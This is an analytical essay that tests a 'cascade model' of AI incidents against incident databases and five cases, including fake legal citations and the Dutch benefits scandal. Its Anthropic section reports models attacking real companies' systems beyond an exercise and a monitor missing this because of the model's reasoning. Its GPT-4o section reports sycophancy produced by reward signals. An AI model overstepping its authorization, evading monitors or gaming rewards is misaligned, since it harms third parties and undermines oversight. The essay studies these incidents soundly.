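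Some incidents do fit the origin claim. In cases where lawyers and litigants submitted AI-generated falsehoods to courts, Li and colleagues recorded both hallucination by the model and improper use by the person who had not checked its output, and they consider both failures necessary for the harm. The hallucination came first, as the cascade model predicts, but addressing either failure could have prevented the harm.

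The figures show that AI incidents don't always begin with a flaw in the model, because many involve a system that worked as its maker or user intended. The figures are less decisive about whether most incidents begin with such a flaw. In the children's study, 470 more incidents would have to count as model failures to give the model a majority, which is more than the entire disputed category of contextual norms. In Hoffmann's random sample, 12 more would be enough. But even then, most incidents would involve an AI failure without necessarily beginning with one, since some of those failures probably followed from earlier decisions about what to buy or how to use it.

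I think model flaws are common in AI incidents but are a poor default assumption about where incidents begin. The share of recorded incidents that begin with a model flaw also depends on what people use AI for. If more people used image generators for fraud, that share would fall even if models made as many mistakes as before.

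## Do harms go on to affect organizations and institutions?

An incident could begin outside the AI model and still spread the way the cascade model predicts, with harm to a person causing harm to an organization and then to an institution. Testing this requires looking at what happened after the first harm, which is easy to misread.

In October 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that AI-generated nude images of female students had reportedly circulated among their classmates. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes the response. Parents organized and demanded that the school do more, and the principal promised to raise awareness. Police opened an investigation, although they had recovered no images. The local council acknowledged the incident, New Jersey committed to drafting new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill on intimate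 deepfakes.

These events follow the cascade model's order, from individuals to an organization to public institutions. But the harm fell on the students, and the school, police and legislators were reacting to it.

### Harm, response and society-wide harm

The transmission claim requires a later harm that would not have happened without the earlier one. Two other things can look like transmission, and the table uses the example of the hospital with the triage model to show how the three differ.

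| What happened | Example | Did harm spread from one level to the next? |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier harm damages an organization or institution | Patients hear about the missed heart attack and go elsewhere, so the hospital loses income | Yes, if they would otherwise have come |
| An organization or institution responds | The regulator opens an investigation | No |
| The harm is society-wide from the start | Every hospital in the region uses the same model, and one outage stops triage everywhere | No, because no earlier harm caused it |

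A response can itself cost an organization money. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. The harm to users' privacy reached the company through the court, which suffered no obvious damage from the case. The cascade model instead places courts last, as institutions that suffer damage. A systems analyst would call the court's pressure on Meta a control action.

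*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* counts harms and responses separately. Of its 202 incidents, 90 involved concrete harm, 74 led to sanctions or corrections, and 111 drew admonishment, mostly public criticism. An incident could fall into more than one group. At least 21 incidents (111 minus 90) drew admonishment without any identified concrete harm, so counting admonishment as harm would overstate the harm done.

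The same distinction appears in an entry in the OECD's monitor about people who used AI through smart glasses to cheat in exams. The model that labeled the entry classed the exams' loss of fairness as harm to institutions and the government's measures as a response. The harm reached an institution directly, because the AI did what the cheats wanted and no individual had to be harmed before the exam lost some of its value.

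### Who responds after an incident

Richards and her co-authors give reasons to doubt that responses are even a rough measure of how far harm spreads. They analyzed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. Since 2023, the database's editors had tried to tag official responses from the organizations that developed or deployed the AI system. They had tagged 163 reports, which belonged to 48 incidents.

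Only five of these reports were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. (The paper also gives the total as 64 in one place, but 163 fits its statement that 97 percent failed to qualify.) The others recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners and legislators, or remarks that journalists and regulators had obtained from the companies. In those remarks, the companies often shifted the blame. When Sports Illustrated was accused of publishing articles by invented authors, its publisher blamed an outside supplier. When an algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer replied that customers could adjust it.

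Surprisingly, responses were also less common when it was clear whom to hold responsible. Incidents in which the same organization had developed and deployed the system made up 45 percent of the database but only 33 percent of the incidents with responses. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of those with responses. Most of them involved deepfakes, and Richards and colleagues suggest that victims' lack of any recourse moved other people to act.

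With only 48 incidents, a few prominent cases can change these shares considerably, and the number of reports per incident depends partly on how long a volunteer searched. Still, the responses seem to reflect outrage and the lack of a remedy more than how far the harm had spread. The victim's status may matter too. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but when a later incident harmed another organization, it opened an investigation within a month. This compares only two cases, and Richards and colleagues call their evidence on the point tentative.

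### Harm to the companies behind chatbots

The evidence that best supports the idea that harms spread to organizations concerns chatbots. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 in which all or large parts of the conversation were public. They classed the main harm to the deployer as reputational in 87 percent of these, legal liability in just over 10 percent, and financial in two cases.

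In one of the two, Google's Bard chatbot gave inaccurate information in a promotional video, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value. The wrong output seriously damaged an organization, but the harm skipped the level of users, because investors could react to the video even if no user had acted on the wrong answer.

The 87 percent figure can't show how often chatbot failures harm deployers, because Le Jeune and colleagues included an incident only if it could harm the deployer. They also counted low-severity incidents, which they define as having no immediate effect on the deployer's business or reputation. If a chatbot gives a customer a rude answer and the company never hears about it again, the incident can still appear under reputational harm, a label that in such cases describes the kind of harm the company risked.

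The deployers' responses are more informative. They made no operational change in 69 percent of incidents, patched the system in 19 percent, and shut it down in 12 percent. A company may change nothing even after real damage to its reputation, so the 69 percent does not prove that those deployers were unharmed. It does suggest that most of these failures were not serious enough to make the deployer act.

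Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76 percent of the incidents to flaws in the AI model. They had selected conversations in which the AI misbehaved, so this figure seems to be weak evidence for the cascade model's claim that incidents start with such flaws. All four researchers work for Giskard, which sells testing tools for AI systems.

### What companies tell their investors

Large companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. If AI incidents often did serious damage to these companies, the filings should contain some sign of it.

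Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system in at least one incident. Language models labeled both the 9,001 incidents and the filings' passages about AI using the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the main model agreed closely with a human coder (kappa of about 0.9 on each).

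The researchers then excluded most incidents, 6,771 of them because no company that provided or deployed the system filed with the SEC. For the 1,901 with filings both before and after the incident, they checked whether a company involved had already disclosed this type of risk, and whether it disclosed the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself.

| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
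|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed afterward** | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| **Not disclosed afterward** | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents therefore involve a type of risk that the company did not disclose before or after the incident. The 845 incidents in the first cell mainly show that the company had issued a warning in advance, not that harm reached it. In August 2018, Microsoft told investors that the data behind its AI might "contain biased information". That November, a researcher reported that Microsoft's software attributed more negative emotions to the faces of Black basketball players than to those of white players. Microsoft left its warning unchanged in the next filing. The incident counts as disclosed, although nothing in the filings indicates that it affected Microsoft.

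A better sign would be a filing that changed because of the incident. In 33 cases (1.7 percent), a company's filing reported the incident. In another 23 (1 percent), the company revised an existing warning to name the technology, product, feature or harm involved. After a fatal crash, for example, Tesla revised a warning in July 2022 to name its Full Self-Driving feature. The two groups total 56 incidents, or 3 percent. The total rises to 198, or 10 percent, if we add every case in which a company disclosed the type of risk for the first time or said more about it than before.

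Even many of those changes probably had little to do with the incident. Across all the filings, companies began to disclose a new type of AI risk on 972 occasions. Only 6 percent of these came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company. Most of them, 94 percent, came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies started disclosing AI risks around the same time in response to a shared shock. They also cite an earlier study by Chincholikar and Chawla, which looked for incidents in SEC filings and found that companies disclosed the specific incident in 1.3 percent of cases.

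### Why disclosure does not measure harm

These figures describe only what appears in a company's formal record. An incident can do real damage without appearing there, partly because the legal test for disclosure depends on the company's size. A warehouse injury is serious for the worker and may cost Amazon money, but an investor in Amazon could reasonably ignore it. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents.

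The test also leaves out harm to other people unless that harm becomes a cost to the company. Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power. The same contrast appears within individual companies such as Alphabet, which had already disclosed the type of risk for 66 percent of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

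Allmendinger and colleagues suspect that social system harms seldom lead to losses for the company, because these harms fall on the public at large and rarely give any one person a legal claim. But they observed only disclosures, so they cannot rule out that some companies suffered undisclosed losses.

The sample is also a poor match for the organizations in the cascade model. The model's middle link is typically a hospital, police force or employer that bought an AI system and relied on it, and few of these file with the SEC. Private AI companies do not file either, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Among the companies that do file, those that had only deployed a system had disclosed the type of risk before 24 percent of incidents, compared with 58 percent for those that had only provided one.

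If companies mostly disclose what the law requires, the filings do support the narrower conclusion that few of the recorded incidents damaged a large listed company enough to matter to its investors. But a single lawsuit might close a small clinic, and the closure would not appear in any securities filing.

### Harm to institutions

Evidence that harm spreads to institutions is harder to find, and some apparent evidence comes from how researchers sort incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues place 17 percent of incidents at the systemic layer, where harm started in society and did not have to pass through a user and a company first. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of incidents that spread furthest. When Google's search changes cut traffic to Turkish news outlets, for example, the threat to press freedom did not depend on earlier harm to any reader.

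Labels for the victim have a similar limit. According to *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, the analysis of 639 incidents by de Miguel Velázquez and colleagues sorts the affected parties into users, subjects, institutions and the public. The separate category for institutions is useful because many schemes merge them with society. But labeling an institution as the victim does not show whether someone else was harmed first, or whether that earlier harm contributed to the institution's.

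The codebook behind *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* asks for two harms per incident, one to an individual child or small group and one to a population or institution. Of the 1,331 incidents, 1,329 have a harm of the second kind. This is not strong evidence that harms spread, because the pairing largely reflects the coding instructions. Coders were not free to leave the second field empty when the harm stopped with the child.

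The coding of single cases confirms this. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. The coders recorded "loss of life" as the individual harm and "damage to public health" as the wider one. Both codes describe the same death, and the second does not identify any further event that the death caused. The coders also recorded a wider harm but no individual harm in 110 incidents, because the reports did not support an individual one. If harms spread outward from individuals, such incidents should be uncommon, although thin reporting could also produce them.

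The researchers state that their pairings record association, not cause. Some pairings do describe real spread. For example, fake nude images of one student may travel through an entire school and distress dozens of others. But that harm spreads from person to person and may never damage the school as an organization.

The codebook had labels for market distortion, damage to critical infrastructure, declining quality of services, and loss of trust in public information, but the coders used none of them as the wider harm in any of the 1,331 incidents. This cannot show that such damage is rare in general, because incidents involving children are unlikely to involve market distortion and each incident could have only one wider harm. It does mean that the near-perfect pairing provides little evidence about harm to institutions.

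### Losing the ability to catch mistakes

If an organization's staff come to rely on AI and stop checking its work, the organization may lose the ability to notice errors, as in the later layers of Okumura's cascade. This harm would not appear in filings, but it would be the most important form of transmission because each missed error would make the next one easier to miss.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain how harms could spread to organizations and institutions. They define overreliance as accepting a wrong output or delegating a task to a system that should not do it. Each of these is a single failure, but extended use can also bring the loss of skill that Ahmed and colleagues describe, which leaves people worse at judging when to trust the system. A hospital department might then reorganize its work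 around the AI and cut back human oversight. If several organizations bought the same system, they would share its weaknesses, and one failure could disrupt them all.

The mechanism is plausible, but the paper argues for it without measuring it in organizations. Its own data come from 1,339 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Three language models labeled each one, and an incident counted as overreliance only if all three agreed that people had relied on AI without adequate checking. The number of such incidents has grown as AI has spread, which we would expect if people used AI more often but checked it just as carefully as before. To show that checking has declined, researchers would need to know how many errors an organization caught before and after it adopted AI.

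In the most relevant experiments that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, people who wrote with the help of a language model produced less varied ideas and settled on similar phrasing, and the effect persisted after they lost access to the AI. Because the experiments were randomized, they are good evidence that AI can have a lasting effect on how individuals work. But they don't show that it can cause institutional failures, such as a hospital no longer noticing missed heart attacks.

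None of these studies measured how well an organization or institution could detect and correct errors before and after it began using AI. A convincing study of the hospital would compare it with a similar one that bought the same model but kept its second assessment. The researchers would also have to separate the effect of the AI from that of the staffing cut that paid for it.

In some cases, however, organizations corrected themselves after harm came to light. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries in US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite an audit that published differences in commercial AI systems' accuracy across groups, after which the providers narrowed the gaps. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Richards and colleagues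 report that police in Detroit changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

In these cases, outside pressure led organizations to change what they did, which the cascade model's one-way flow leaves out. These are also the easiest cases to find, because organizations announce recalls and new police policies but don't announce that a department has gradually stopped checking its AI.

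## Which documented cases follow the chain, and which do not?

For a few incidents, the documents are detailed enough to show what happened first. The evidence for the five cases below comes mainly from court opinions, official findings or an organization's own account. This section tests each case against the cascade model's four claims: origin, order, transmission and one-way flow. The cases were chosen to cover different kinds of AI and organization, so they show which patterns exist but not how common each pattern is.

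Two rules apply to all the verdicts. A wrong output counts as the origin only if the people relying on the system had no good reason to expect it. An effect from a later level counts against one-way flow only if it helped produce the harm. Remedies made after the harm don't count, because almost any organization changes something after a scandal.

### Invented precedents in court

A divorce case in Georgia comes close to a complete chain. After the final judgment, the wife asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that a published notice was not a proper way to inform her of the lawsuit. The court refused in an order that relied on precedents that did not exist (*Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins, 2025). On June 30, 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing, and penalized the husband's lawyer.

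According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, a lawyer apparently drafted the judge's order that contained the invented cases. Lawyers commonly draft orders for judges in many state courts. The appeals judges suspected that the lawyer had used generative AI because of irregularities in the filings, but nobody proved it.

Harm clearly passed from one step to the next. The wife might have lost even on genuine precedents, but the court had to hear her petition again because its first order rested on invented ones. The OECD's *Georgia Prosecutor Disciplined for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2026) describes a similar case that Georgia's Supreme Court dealt with in 2026. A prosecutor had submitted fabricated or misattributed citations in a murder appeal. The court vacated a lower court's order and suspended the prosecutor from practicing before it for six months.

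These two cases belong to a much larger group. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus some in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate British count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

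Most of these cases involve no law firm, so they lack a link that the cascade model requires. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that people representing themselves account for the majority, and that more than 800 cases involve licensed lawyers. Without a firm, the harm goes straight from the user to the court. When there is a firm, it usually suffers last, after the court has discovered the false citations and punished the lawyer.

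Whether these incidents begin in the AI model depends partly on when they happened. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A lawyer could still plausibly claim then not to know that chatbots invent precedents. By February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit was complaining that the problem had grown despite years of news stories and training courses. Judge Elrod wrote in the same opinion, quoted by TheNigeriaLawyer, that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse.

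Lawyers still need to check the output of specialized legal tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research tools that look up documents before they answer. In recent cases, then, lawyers should expect invented precedents, and the first departure from what is expected is the failure to look them up.

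Courts have mostly responded by enforcing that duty. The Fifth Circuit considered a special rule on generative AI in 2024 but decided that the existing rules for lawyers were enough. Elsewhere, a new court rule requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* notes that judges and their clerks have been involved in such errors too, so courts also have to check their own work.

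The recent decline in cases gives some support to the cascade model's advice to fix the AI model first. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he largely credits better models and tools for the decline. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November and would end at about 200 at that pace, although some decisions may reach the database late.

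But courts were becoming stricter over the same period, so the count doesn't show whether models improved or lawyers became more careful. It also covers only errors that a court noticed. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. Such briefs cite real cases, so the mistakes are harder to spot.

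### A canceled alert near Baltimore

After a bag of chips was mistaken for a gun, people reviewed the alert and reached the right decision, as a joint statement in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows. The children's study, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, therefore misdescribes the procedure when it lists "no human confirmation step before an armed response" as a contributing failure.

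| Time on October 20, 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The detector, made by a company called Omnilert, sends an alert from Kenwood High School |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a school safety specialist from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
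| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Omnilert's account is consistent with this. The company called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). Particle.news' *Bodycam Shows Teen Handcuffed After AI Flags Doritos Bag as Gun* adds that the company said the image closely resembled a gun and was "verified" before it went to the school system. If a person verified the image, that person made the same mistake as the software, and the school system's reviewers then corrected it.

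The problem arose in passing the result to other people. Under the school system's procedure, its safety office calls the police only after validating an alert. Principals and other staff receive both alerts and cancellations, but only for their information. Kenwood's principal did not immediately realize that the reviewers had canceled this alert, a spokesperson said in a report carried by KVIA. It is unclear from the statements whether the cancellation arrived late, which would point to a fault in the notification system, or the principal overlooked it, which would point to training or the design of the notice.

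The children's study does have a point about the police response. Nothing prevented a canceled alert from reaching the police by another route, and the published timeline shows no further check with the reviewers after the principal's call. The alert was reviewed, but the armed response did not depend on the result.

The detector's mistake came first, and the police would not have come without it. But the system is meant to flag possible weapons for people to check, so its users should expect some false alarms. The reviewers dealt with this one within two minutes. The principal's report, 11 minutes after the cancellation, was the first departure from the procedure. If the false alarm rate was much higher than Omnilert had led the schools to expect, the incident's origin could still be the model, but the joint statement doesn't include a rate.

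The school system's remedies also concern communication. It promised to add reminders about the meaning of alerts to annual training, have administrators take concerns directly to senior safety staff, and remind school police officers what to do after hours. None of these changes affects the detector. The school system's timeline supports its diagnosis of a communication failure, although it had an obvious reason not to blame software it had connected to more than 7,000 cameras.

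Beyond the effects on the student and the classmates who saw the search, the published accounts describe public criticism and a review of the procedures. Those are responses, so the case provides no evidence that harm spread to the school system or an institution. Nor did anything at those levels feed back to help cause the search.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday, staff could see that the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

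The causes began in training. OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the responses that score well. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

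The review before release should have caught the problem, but part of it had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and measured how much they liked it, partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. A model trained to win approval was likely to do well on this test. Shared causes like this make the chain formula unreliable.

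The safety tests that could block an OpenAI release focused mainly on harm by malicious users, and no required test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from the user trial and released the update. It later described this as the wrong call.

A defender of the cascade model could object that a company trains every AI model, so tracing a flaw back to a training decision puts its origin in an organization by definition. This objection works against blaming the new reward signal, which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it. It is weaker against blaming the missing test for sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The gap in the review therefore existed before this version of the model, which makes the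 organization the more likely origin.

The GPT‑4o sycophancy case is a much clearer counterexample to one-way flow, because users' ratings shaped the model, which then gave those users and many others worse answers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

It is unclear how much harm the update did. OpenAI acknowledges risks to mental health but does not identify anyone the update harmed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, prompted by a newspaper report about distressed chatbot users, describes the model as endorsing harmful statements. OpenAI was embarrassed and had to withdraw a product, but its account mentions no harm to a court, market or public service.

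### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly demanded repayment of childcare benefits from tens of thousands of families and treated many of them as fraudsters. Official findings leave some dates unclear, but they show that the harsh law and the way officials enforced it came before the tax authority's algorithm and did much of the harm without it.

Under rules that took effect in 2005, parents received the benefit in advance and later had to show what they had paid for childcare. The tax authority read these rules as all or nothing, so parents who could not prove they had paid their full share could lose the benefit for the entire year. A gap of a few hundred euros could leave them owing many thousands. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could take a proportionate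 approach.

Enforcement became harsher in 2013, after news reports that Bulgarian gangs had defrauded the benefits system. The tax authority set up a team to investigate childcare agencies it suspected of fraud, and treated the parents who used them as suspects too. In 2014, it stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used an agency in Eindhoven. The National Ombudsman criticized this in 2017. The authority also refused normal payment plans to parents it classed as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

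The algorithm, a risk-classification model, also dates from 2013. It scored benefit applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. They therefore had little basis for overruling the model.

In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully discriminated by using applicants' nationality in the model. It later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros. The fine also covered two practices outside the model: keeping records of people's second nationality and using nationality to search for organized fraud. The tax authority therefore discriminated in its ordinary work as well as through its software.

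The model made some families more likely to be checked, and its use of nationality made the selection unfair. But families who came under suspicion through their childcare agency faced the same all-or-nothing rule as those with high scores. A perfectly fair model would have changed which families officials checked, but the penalty for a missing receipt would have been just as severe. A proportionate rule would have meant that fewer of the biased model's errors left families deeply in debt, although the model would still have discriminated.

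*Unprecedented Injustice*, the December 2020 report of the parliamentary committee that questioned officials and ministers, also assigned responsibility broadly, to the tax authority, ministers, the administrative courts, and parliament, which had passed the legislation. It found violations of fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021. A later parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), again found failures by the legislature, the government and the courts.

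The main sequence therefore ran from institutions to an organization and then to individuals, the reverse of the cascade model's order. Some of the harm to families later led to harm to the state. The resignation was a response, but the state also lost public trust and had to pay billions of euros in compensation because families had been harmed. Most of this later damage followed from wrongful demands for money and cannot be attributed to the model alone.

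Court rulings and repayment demands also formed a feedback loop. When the Council of State upheld a demand, officials had a legal reason to keep making them, which brought more parents before the courts under the same strict reading of the law.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic tests the cyberattack capabilities of its Claude models with exercises in which they must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional network. In 2026 it discovered four incidents in which models had instead gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems. Anthropic began reviewing its past tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident involving its own models. It found three of the incidents on July 24 and began notifying the affected companies on July 27. It did not find the earliest incident, which dated from January, until August.

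The first account of the incidents, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on July 30 and attributed them mainly to operational errors. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had left access open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company noticed the open connection until the review.

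A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It also identified two problems in the models' behavior. In September, after a closer investigation, Anthropic withdrew its earlier claim that the models had acted because they believed the real systems were part of a simulation. It had relied too much on the models' written reasoning when making that claim. Anthropic now found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly.

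The September assessment is unusually useful for questions of cause because Anthropic restarted the models at chosen points in the incidents and changed the information they saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, usually continued when the edited evidence made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

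An internal research model stopped attacking on its own once it concluded that its target was real. This may have been luck, since it continued in most of the reruns.

The models' behavior affected the outcome even in the same faulty environment. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models may have recognized that the test was a simulation.

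In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organizations.

The misconfiguration was still necessary for the four incidents in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the same outside partner had built all four tests. That explains why the models could reach real systems, but not why they continued after seeing signs that the systems were real. The article therefore goes too far in concluding that the problem lay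 in the supply chain for evaluations rather than in four independent model failures.

The open connection existed before the models acted, so the first departure came from Anthropic and its partner. The models' behavior was a second cause that did not follow from the first, though it may have had organizational causes of its own. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, including some that a model could complete only by cheating, contributed to the problem. During a month-long freeze that began in April, it flagged more than 10 percent of its training environments for defects. Human reviewers had earlier dismissed some warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. The September assessment found no definitive root cause.

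Another test shows how the same flaw could get past two stages of a chain. Anthropic checked whether a monitoring system it uses elsewhere would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

The models harmed outside companies directly, without first affecting a user or damaging Anthropic. The two companies Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not previously detected the activity. Anthropic is investigating its own models and test procedures, and has engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to conduct a separate review.

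### The verdicts

None of the five cases fits all four claims. The claim of one-way flow fits three cases, more than any other claim, but partly because two of those three involved little or no documented harm at later levels that could have flowed back.

| Case | Did it begin in the AI model? | Did harm follow the predicted order? | Did each harm cause the next? | Did harm flow only one way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
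| Invented precedents | Yes in early cases; doubtful now that the risk is well known | No; the firm is absent or suffers last | Yes, from the false citation to the court's order | Yes, within a single case |
| Baltimore weapons detector | Probably not; reviewers had canceled the false alarm | Only as far as the student | Not shown beyond the student | Yes |
| GPT-4o update | Probably not; a known risk had no required test | No; company decisions and users' ratings shaped the model first | Not shown beyond users and OpenAI | No; users' ratings helped cause the flaw |
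| Dutch childcare benefits | No; the law and its strict enforcement came first | No; it mainly ran from institutions to families | Partly; harm to families later damaged the state | No; court rulings reinforced officials' practice |
| Anthropic's tests | No; the open connection came first, but the models' behavior was a separate cause | No; it went directly to outside companies | Only from the models' actions to those companies | Yes |

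## What does a systems analysis of an AI incident add?

The five cases count against the cascade model, but they don't show that a systems analysis would have explained them better. A fairer comparison would analyze the same incident with both models. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) provides the systems analysis for such a comparison. Walsh and Schulker, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, used CAST to investigate a health-care algorithm that underestimated how much help Black patients needed.

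### Losses and hazards in 100 incidents

Walsh and Schulker began by reviewing 100 cases from the AI Incident Database. Annotators had already labeled part of the database with a taxonomy from CSET, the Georgetown center that published Hoffmann's study. Walsh and Schulker used those labels to keep only incidents in which AI played a meaningful role and a specific person or organization suffered tangible harm or narrowly escaped it. They do not explain whether the 100 were all the qualifying incidents or a selection. The filter excludes harm with no identifiable victim, such as a gradual loss of public trust.

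They found seven recurring losses and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property, mainly from AI systems that move, though medical decision tools also contributed. Losses of freedom and of income or benefits were also common, mainly where AI supported decisions in courts, workplaces and social services. The usual hazard behind the physical losses was a failure to keep a minimum distance, as when a car gets too close to a pedestrian. The losses of freedom and income usually occurred because somebody imposed a sanction or withheld a benefit.

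None of these losses or hazards is specific to AI, partly because CAST defines a hazard without including its cause. A car too close to a pedestrian is the same hazard whether a person or a program is driving. We can therefore infer little from the finding about how often AI was at fault. The finding is still useful in practice because engineers and officials have long experience of keeping vehicles apart and checking decisions about benefits. Walsh and Schulker add that the unsafe control actions and the solutions may still be specific to AI.

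### A CAST analysis of Incident 124

Incident 124 in the database concerns "high-risk care management", a program that gives patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use a commercial algorithm to decide who gets them. Kroll and colleagues also discuss this algorithm, whose developers used cost as a measure of illness.

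Walsh and Schulker define the loss as death or injury and the hazard as a failure to enroll high-risk patients. Developers trained the algorithm on past insurance claims to predict patients' future costs. According to Walsh and Schulker, the program automatically enrolled patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. Researchers later found that Black patients in the program were much sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that the program was leaving out other Black patients who should have been enrolled.

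The control structure covers one health system. Administrators approve or reject the algorithm, and engineers train it. The algorithm enrolls some patients and refers others to doctors, who can enroll them too. Clinical data about the patients flows back to the doctors and the algorithm.

| Controller | Part in the loss | Walsh and Schulker's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved an algorithm that predicted a poor substitute for need | They could not see how it worked and had no feedback on its performance in use |
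| Engineers | Chose cost as the substitute | They knew little of the medical and social context, had no better measure, and lacked the same feedback |
| Algorithm | Did not select patients with complex needs | It predicted future claims |
| Doctors | Did not select those patients either | The algorithm made some assignments automatically, and doctors trusted it and had a similar bias |

The most useful entry is the missing feedback. Nobody in the structure regularly learned whether the program was reaching the sickest patients. Walsh and Schulker suggest that a hospital could have found out by tracking the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients. They also conclude that the algorithm had too much authority and that the doctors and administrators had knowledge the engineers needed.

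They make four recommendations:

- Include medical experts and diverse panels in designing and reviewing the algorithm.
- Predict something other than insurance costs, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
- Publish anonymized results of the algorithm's decisions so that people can spot differences between groups.
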